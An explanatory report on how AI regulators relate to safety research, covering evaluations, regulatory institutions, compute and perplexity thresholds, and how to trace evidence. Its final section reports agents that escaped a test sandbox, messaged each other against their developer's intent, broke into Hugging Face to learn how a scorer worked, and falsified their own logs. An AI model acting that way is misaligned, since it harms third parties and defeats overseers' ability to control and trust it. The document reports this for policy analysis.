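# Joining AI regulation to safety research, and building technical research capacity inside regulators

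## What regulators of AI need to know, and who tells them

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Governments are writing these rules while researchers are still working out how to measure what such models can do and which tests would show that one is safe. Several governments have therefore hired their own researchers. People in the field disagree about how closely governments should join rule-making to research, and how much of the research they need to do themselves.

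A regulator is a public body that sets rules within the limits of a statute, checks whether companies follow them, and acts against companies that do not. In AI, much of the knowledge this takes is technical, even for a simple duty such as requiring developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. One such ability is helping someone with no training in chemistry make a weapon. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for the most powerful general-purpose models, but US policy does not. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, encourages but does not require developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

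### From writing the rule to enforcing it

To write the rule, the regulator has to decide which models it covers, which abilities count as dangerous, what test a developer must run, and what result is bad enough to hold back a release. The AI Act decides coverage by a proxy, presuming that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing work. Computing work is easier to measure than ability, but the regulator still depends on the company to report it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research, and noted that no method existed for verifying that someone is training a large model.

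Suppose the developer then reports that it ran the test and that the model gave a novice little help. The developer could have fully complied with the rule and still produced a reassuring result that is weak evidence of safety. To check the result, the regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried, because a half-hearted effort can make a capable model look harmless. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) uses the term "evaluation-capability gap" for cases in which evaluators underestimate a system. The regulator also needs to know whether the developer tested the version it plans to sell, with the same tools and safeguards attached.

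Regulators need stronger evidence for enforcement, because a company facing a fine or a ban will contest it. If the regulator's test and the company's test disagree, someone has to explain which is better and why. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the duty changes as research advances, and an official who does not know the state of the art cannot say whether a company fell short of it. In 2024 the state of the art was limited. Reuel and colleagues pointed to a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which found that no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. Researchers were often unsure that existing tests measured what they were meant to measure. Choosing a remedy also requires further testing, because ordering a developer to add a filter makes sense only if the filter works.

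### Evaluations and safety cases

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published one that closely fits the chemical example. Scale developed the test, DualChem, with the US government's AI testing unit. Its 600 chemistry questions have ambiguous "dual-use" applications, meaning the same procedure could yield something useful or harmful. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as risk rose and less often as benefit rose, but they found no such pattern.

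Accuracy on exam questions is at best a stand-in for uplift, which is how much a model adds to what its user could already do. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to watch real novices attempt a harmless substitute task with and without the model. The test also sets no score above which a model counts as too dangerous, so a regulator would still have to judge whether 67 per cent is too high. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This first test appeared 20 months after Scale and the government unit announced their partnership in February 2025.

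A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the chemical example, the developer might argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help a novice. Or it might concede that the model has this knowledge but argue that the safeguards keep users from getting it. Tests with the safeguards switched off provide evidence about the model's knowledge, while attempts to break the safeguards show how well they work. Because the reasoning is written out, an official who can spot a missing step can challenge it.

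Even good evaluations leave some doubt. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its new institute would not aim to designate any system as "safe", because evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do.

### Who supplies the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. A developer has the model, its training records and the people who built it, and can test at any stage, while the regulator sees what the developer hands over. The developer therefore knows more about its product than the regulator does, a problem known as information asymmetry. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the top technology companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. A developer also wants to release its model on time, which gives it more reason than anyone else to interpret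 ambiguous results favorably.

Such dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. Even without bribery, officials who learn everything they know about a technology from the companies that sell it may come to share those companies' views of which tests are reasonable and which risks are far-fetched. Capture can produce demanding rules as well as lax ones. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements can act as entry barriers and so favour the largest developers.

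Outside evaluators are organisations other than developers and governments that test models or review a developer's safety claims. They can specialise, and they can run one test across many companies' models, as Scale did. But an evaluator has a reason to please a developer that picks it, pays it and can drop it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the British and American governments also test models themselves. The proposal recommends a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not depend on developers for either.

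Academics have no product to launch, and they publish their methods for others to check, but they usually lack the access they need. Reuel and colleagues point out that without "white-box" access (access to a model's internals), outsiders have only limited means of finding out what data went into it. Universities also tend to reward new results, while a regulator needs much routine testing, repeated on every new model.

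Government researchers can work with secret information. Testing whether a model can help someone make chemical weapons requires knowing which steps a novice would find hard, and states keep some of that knowledge secret. The UK government argued on these grounds that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security. Although public researchers do not rely on a model's sales, they depend on ministers, who have their own interests. Working for the state also does not by itself give researchers access to a company's systems. A government laboratory that tests only what developers volunteer leaves in place much of the gap in knowledge between developers and government that it was set up to reduce.

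### AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government founded it with a policy paper rather than an Act of Parliament, and wrote in that paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release and informs policymakers about what it finds. It cannot compel a developer to submit a model or delay one, so in the chemical example the company would still decide whether to release the model, however good AISI's test was.

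The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration established it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (ExecutiveGov). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025 according to an opinion piece published the next day (Carvao, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. By 30 September, when NIST updated its *Careers at CAISSI*, the unit had become the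 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The unit's work has changed less than its name. FedScoop judged in June 2025 that its primary role was more or less the same as before, and the task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It cannot compel anything. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying "we're not going to regulate it". The terms of the voluntary testing can also be hard to learn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported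 in September that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August.

CAISSI's legal basis is also weak, because it rests on executive decisions. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the unit in law, and a House committee advanced it on 25 June 2026. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename the unit again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee was still at the stage of publishing principles, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). CAISSI formally reports to the director of NIST, but a November report, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), said its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office.

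The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024 and placed the office inside the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, so it is part of a department and not a separate agency. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to withdraw it, and that the Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.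 The companies' duties had begun a year earlier, but Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) notes that the Commission could neither investigate nor fine during that year.

The office's founding decision also tasks it with developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it. In May 2026, Christoph judged that the office was significantly short of resources for its mandate, and that the pool of independent people qualified to evaluate frontier models was even smaller.

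### Two claims

AISI and CAISI produce evidence but have no power to act on it, while the AI Office has that power and may appoint outside experts to do its evaluations. Judging either arrangement requires separating two claims that people often conflate. Reuel and colleagues defend something close to both. They call for research on the gaps in current rules and for more technical expertise inside governing institutions.

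One claim is that governments must for some time couple regulation with research, so that findings regularly change the rules and the needs of rule-makers set research questions. The reason given is that the tests are still unsettled, so a rule that fixes today's chemistry test in law may soon require companies to run a bad one. The coupling can be temporary because inspectors can apply a test without a research programme once it has settled. The drawback is that companies find it hard to plan around rules that keep changing.

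The other claim is that part of the research has to happen inside government. That requires in-house research capacity, meaning the staff, computing power and access that let a public body produce and check technical evidence itself. Those who doubt this claim can accept everything in the previous paragraph and still prefer that government buy the research from outside.

Someone can consistently support joining AI regulation to safety research without supporting research capacity inside regulators. A regulator could employ only lawyers and inspectors, while universities and outside evaluators develop its chemistry tests under public contract. An expert panel could review the results twice a year, and the regulator could revise the required test on the panel's advice. Research and regulation would then shape each other, even though no civil servant had ever run an evaluation. Researchers inside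 government, in turn, may have no power to set rules. AISI has had researchers there since 2023, but under its founding paper it "will not determine government regulation".

The argument for joining AI regulation to safety research therefore needs a further premise to show that regulators should employ their own researchers. Perhaps a regulator without researchers cannot tell good advice from bad, or cannot find advisers who have no stake in the answer. Perhaps only a state may hold some of the evidence. These are factual questions about institutions, and the answers may differ from one rule to the next. A test of whether an AI model helps people make chemical weapons, which draws on state secrets, makes a stronger case for government laboratories than a check on whether a company has published a summary of its training data.

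## Deciding which rules rest on unsettled research

Some AI rules would work just as well without further research. For example, a law that forbids companies from punishing employees who report a danger doesn't require measuring any model, but a law against releasing models that score above a threshold depends on the test, the threshold, and the link between the score and real harm. Regulators can therefore work out which rules have the stronger case for being tied to research.

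### The Sentinel argument

In June 2023 Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, proposed a British national laboratory to test and control AI, under the placeholder name Sentinel. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published the report as the joint work of the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. Its reason for wanting a laboratory that would also advise regulators was that "regulation is research; research is regulation". The passage is only a few sentences long, and the reasoning is easier to check as numbered premises:

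1. Nobody can yet reduce AI models to laws and theories that would predict what they do.
2. People keep discovering new abilities in models that already exist.
3. So a rule that fixes a number, a test or a list of dangerous abilities will soon miss its target.
4. So rule-making for AI needs a standing research effort.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues state the first two, then propose a joint programme of regulation and research. That proposal also depends on the third, which they don't state.

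They also write that AI regulation will probably look very different from earlier regulation in other fields. Governments did regulate many older industries before the science was settled. This weakens only the claim that AI is unique, because a regulator that acts early and then changes its rules after each accident is also coupling regulation with research, though slowly and with harm to the public. A good record can also mislead a regulator that learns this way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the 1986 disaster.

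### How the premises hold up in 2026

Researchers have laws for forecasting one property of a model, its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first and longest stage of training. But a regulator needs to forecast performance on tasks, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* describes that as an unsolved problem. The study covered five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on whether the model gives the right answer more probability than each wrong one, so a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

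Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple disagree. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they found that a simple power law describes how the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests changes with the training budget, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. Each doubling of the budget shrinks the remaining shortfall, on that logarithmic scale, by the same proportion. If the result holds widely, the first premise is too strong. But a regulator cannot use a law fitted to popular tests to predict when a model will be able to help a novice make a weapon. In November 2026 OpenAI published several years of its loss figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear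 at which point on the scale.

The second premise has held up better. An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, often scores higher when testers give it more computing power per attempt, so a test that uses little computing power can miss an ability that a user with more would find. Models have also become harder to test reliably. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its February 2026 edition that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

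Access to a company's records does not always remove the doubt either. In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic had METR redact was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Information asymmetry was therefore only part of the problem.

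Fixed tests go out of date quickly. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months: the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. The paper combines many benchmarks statistically into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. A regulator could use this scale to follow progress over time, but not to determine which point on it is dangerous.

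A rule can also go out of date because it requires testing at the wrong time. In 2023, a requirement to test the finished model before release would have looked sensible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models this way, through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that several recent incidents arose too early in development for tests of the final version to have caught them. Apollo has a financial interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to sell the deeper kind of assessment it recommends.

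AISI, which does not have that interest, reached a similar view. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out its priorities as of 12 October, says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the gaps as appearing during training and evaluation cycles. AISI wants to work out new practices with developers that might later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It is developing the practices first because it does not yet know what a standard should contain, which fits the Sentinel argument well.

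The third premise fails, though, for rules that don't specify a measurement, such as whistleblower protections. The EU's requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations doesn't specify a test either, so officials have to keep up with the research.

### Would liability or rules on conduct need less science?

Some people who would rather regulate through liability oppose moving to a standing research effort. If a developer must pay for the harm its model causes, the state does not have to choose a test or threshold in advance, and the developer, who knows the most about the model, has a reason to look for dangers.

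Relying on liability reduces the science that a government needs before it acts, but courts will still need much of that science later. A judge has to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the developer took reasonable care, which depends on what testing could have revealed. Casper and colleagues suggest making this easier by letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. The comparison shows who fell behind the industry, although an entire industry can be careless. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. Liability without a duty to keep records could therefore leave everyone with less evidence.

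Rules on company conduct fall in between. A government can require developers to secure their models, report incidents and monitor the AI agents they use internally without knowing exactly what any model can do. Incident reporting needs little more than a workable definition of an incident, but a duty to monitor agents lowers the risk only if the monitoring system catches bad behaviour, which takes experiments to find out. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British AI policy. They included liability, pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims, so the committee evidently did not think that liability would make the other two unnecessary.

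### Listing what a rule assumes

A regulator can find out how much research a rule needs by working through it in order:

1. Write down what the rule requires, whom it covers, and what happens to a company that breaks it.
2. List the factual statements that must be true for the rule to reduce the harm. They usually concern what someone will measure, how the measurement relates to a dangerous ability, how the ability relates to harm, where the line should fall, and how companies will change their behaviour once the rule exists.
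3. Ask whether each statement is settled.
4. For each unsettled one, ask what a mistake would cost in either direction, and what study would reduce the doubt.

"Settled" needs a definition, or lobbyists will supply their own. A reasonable standard is that people with no stake in the answer, using different methods, get the same result on new models, and that someone has compared the result with what happened in actual use. Few claims about frontier models would fully meet this standard today, but a regulator often has to act anyway, which is why the fourth step is included.

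Without that step, the procedure could become an excuse for delay. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may burden companies with useless rules, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Casper and colleagues think that policymakers have too often chosen to wait, and that industries encourage them to. In 1965, a cancer doctor testified that the US Congress should do nothing about tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements, unattributed, beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

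The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, though it does not show that everyone who makes the demand is stalling. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas evidence is still missing for several of the gravest risks from frontier AI models. The climate debate of the 1980s is a closer comparison, because scientists were predicting damage that nobody could yet fully observe.

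Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules, which produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and having third parties assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine and the UK only one, by having an AI safety institute. Twenty-one months later, the Commons committee still listed mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and statutory powers of access to models as gaps.

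The distinction answers much of the worry about delay, but it makes process rules look a little easier than they are. A required risk assessment is only as reliable as the methods behind it, and reports will not improve policy if nobody in government can tell a careful one from a careless one. Process rules let a government start before the science is ready, but they also increase its need for people who can evaluate the reports it receives.

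### First example: the EU's computing threshold

The AI Act's presumption of high capability begins at 10²⁵ training operations, and for most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the count:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text used to train it. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10 per cent below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the stricter duties, although a model's behaviour doesn't change in any particular way between those two figures.

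| What the threshold assumes | How settled it is |
|---|---|
| Someone can count the operations | The arithmetic is settled. Checking a developer's count from outside is not. |
| More training computation gives a more capable model | Broadly true for similar models of the same period. It weakens as developers get more out of each operation. |
| Ability comes from training | Only partly true, because computation at the time of use adds to it. |
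| More capable models are more dangerous | It depends on the danger, and on the safeguards. |
| Concern should begin at about 10²⁵ | This is a judgement, and no measurement of harm fixes the number. |

The third row has become more important since the EU chose the number. The Act counts the computation used in training, including later rounds, but not the computation that users or developers use when running the model. If the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model let it work ten times longer on each problem, or make many attempts and keep the best, its results might well improve, but its official count would not change. The second row is weakening too. A commentator from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that efficiency gains, rather than more computing power, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

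Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but they defend thresholds because, until agencies can evaluate models well, cost and compute thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available". They add that errors do little harm under a process rule. If a threshold triggers only a duty to register, a developer whose harmless model crosses it just has to do some paperwork. The assumptions behind such a threshold can support a registration duty, but they are too shaky to support a ban, because the same error could then destroy a useful product.

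The duties in the AI Act, which include evaluating a model and reducing its risks, are heavier than registration and much lighter than a ban. The Act also allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A company whose model exceeds it may argue that the presumption should not apply, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. To designate such a model, however, officials have to recognise from its abilities that it is dangerous, which requires the same evaluations that the threshold substitutes for. The EU therefore needs research to correct the rule's mistakes, even though it could write the rule without much.

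### Second example: limits tied to perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different metric for the whole industry to share, perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. These limits would be promises between companies, but a regulator could write them into a rule, which would rest on the same assumptions.

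To measure perplexity, testers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the text. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on that code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments at each step. OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

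Pachocki argues that loss has remained a reliable gauge of raw capability while benchmarks have gone stale within months. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a critic of the measure, partly agrees. He calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, but he objects to using loss alone as the basis for a limit.

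A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies, and at present they are not. Each developer tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that scores vary with how a developer splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A neutral body could fix part of this by keeping a secret set of test documents and calculating the loss per character, so that the splitting no longer mattered.

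The limit also assumes that loss keeps track of what a model can do. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before the stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers and so teach the model to reason, write code and solve problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's article that set the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

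| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 would be equally far from any limit on loss, though o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 would be closer to the limit than o3, though it is the weaker model. Three of Anthropic's own models have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Anthropic built the index and competes with OpenAI, so a regulator should want someone else to repeat the comparison. But before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had raised the same problem using only OpenAI's numbers, which show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

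A further assumption is that the measure will still work once companies have a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan argues that it is easy to game. Developers usually tune their models to score well on a test, but under a cap they would benefit from scoring low, and oaoage reports his point that choices about training or the test's format can change the score. A company could also obey the limit honestly and still defeat its purpose by pretraining less and putting the savings into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Nobody has tried such a cap, so his prediction about companies' behaviour is untested, but it follows from the incentive, and the table shows how much ability reinforcement learning can add.

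The last item is the milestone that would let developers pass a limit. It requires a way to measure how well people can monitor AI, and someone to confirm the result. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies and using several measures at once, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, such as the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are no more settled. METR and Anthropic, for example, could not agree on a single reading of the evidence when METR was studying how much AI speeds up research.

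A regulator who followed the procedure could reasonably require developers to publish their loss curves now. A sudden steepening in a curve is useful information even if other companies' numbers aren't comparable, and a misleading curve does limited damage. A binding cap on loss would need more research to produce a common test, a second measure taken after reinforcement learning, and some evidence about how companies respond to a cap. The research on companies' responses can't be finished until at least one company has been subject to a cap.

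### When the coupling could loosen

Researchers will settle the assumptions behind different rules at different times, so some rules can become less closely tied to ongoing research before others. For rules about dangerous abilities, the most important change would be an agreed test that predicts harm in use. Several organisations would have to run it on the same model and get nearly the same result. Scores before release would have to correspond to the misuse and accidents that followed, and continue to do so for new generations of models, including those that can recognise when they are being tested.

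Governments have made some progress on the first of these. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. The members were still discussing open questions, particularly how to evaluate agents. Agreeing on a method makes results repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing.

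Checking scores against harm is slower because it requires records of harm. Without mandatory incident reporting, a country's researchers will learn mainly about incidents that companies disclose or journalists uncover, and they will not know how many they have missed. A reporting rule needs little science, so a government that wants to stop revising its tests every year has good reason to introduce one early. If the records eventually show that a test predicts harm, inspectors can take it over from the researchers. Someone should keep comparing its scores with the incident reports, since the test could stop predicting harm when training methods change.

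## Finding where AI regulators depend on others' evidence

A regulator that has listed a rule's assumptions will usually have a document to support each one, such as a company's risk report, a notice from another authority or an outside evaluator's assessment. The document's author may be several steps removed from anyone who tested a model. To find out what the regulator knows for itself, someone has to trace each claim back to the people who made the observation.

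### Tracing a claim

Take one sentence on which a decision depends, such as "the attack ended on 13 July", and find the document it came from. The author either observed the fact, worked it out from records or heard it from someone else. If the author heard it, go to that person and ask again. Once the trail reaches a test, a set of records or a witness, four questions show how much the regulator is taking on trust:

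1. Who ran the test?
2. Who chose it?
3. Who saw the raw data?
4. Who could repeat it?

Whoever runs a test decides how much effort goes into it. Choosing a test means deciding which models, dates and records to examine, as well as which benchmark to use. An accurate answer to a narrow question can mislead people who don't know how narrow it was.

Raw data are the records behind a summary, such as complete transcripts of what a model did. A careful reader can sometimes find bad reasoning in a summary, but can't find records that the company left out. For example, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used Anthropic's models. Repeating a test can mean running it again, which requires the model, or reanalysing the same records, which requires only the records.

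If the answer to all four questions is the same company, the regulator has one source, however many documents it holds and even if a government agency published some of them. For example, on 31 July 2026 Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice warning that an incident involving an escaped AI model had affected more organisations than first reported. ThaiCERT was passing on what OpenAI had disclosed, so a regulator that cited both the notice and the disclosure would be citing OpenAI twice.

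### The attack on Hugging Face

The notice concerned an incident in early July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

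OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This evidence did not come from OpenAI, but it covered only what the intruders did on Hugging Face's systems. Investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn which models were responsible, what instructions they had been given and why they acted as they did.

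OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders examine some of them. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions. The first six cover the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

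The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to exchange messages, though OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder had reported that the goal was to steal the test's solutions, but METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many faced tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for some way to get a passing score. The agents' goal matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to restrain agents that respond to a broken test by attacking whatever might help them pass.

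METR's report distinguishes throughout between what its investigators saw and what OpenAI told them, so its claims are unusually easy to trace to their source. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face says it cut the intruders off the same day, and the agents' transcripts support that date. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. METR had no mandate to check this, so anyone who repeats the June date is relying on OpenAI alone.

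METR had better access to raw data than most outsiders. It received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI selected the transcripts, and its selection affected what METR reported. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board, and METR significantly revised its report. To check that little was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on that board.

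Even complete records would have been flawed, because some of the agents had experimented with falsifying their own logs. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these assistants probably made errors that nobody has caught.

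Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the test, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, which did most of the damage. METR was never able to query that model. Someone with the original records could reanalyse them, but METR's published report does not include enough of them. The investigators included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

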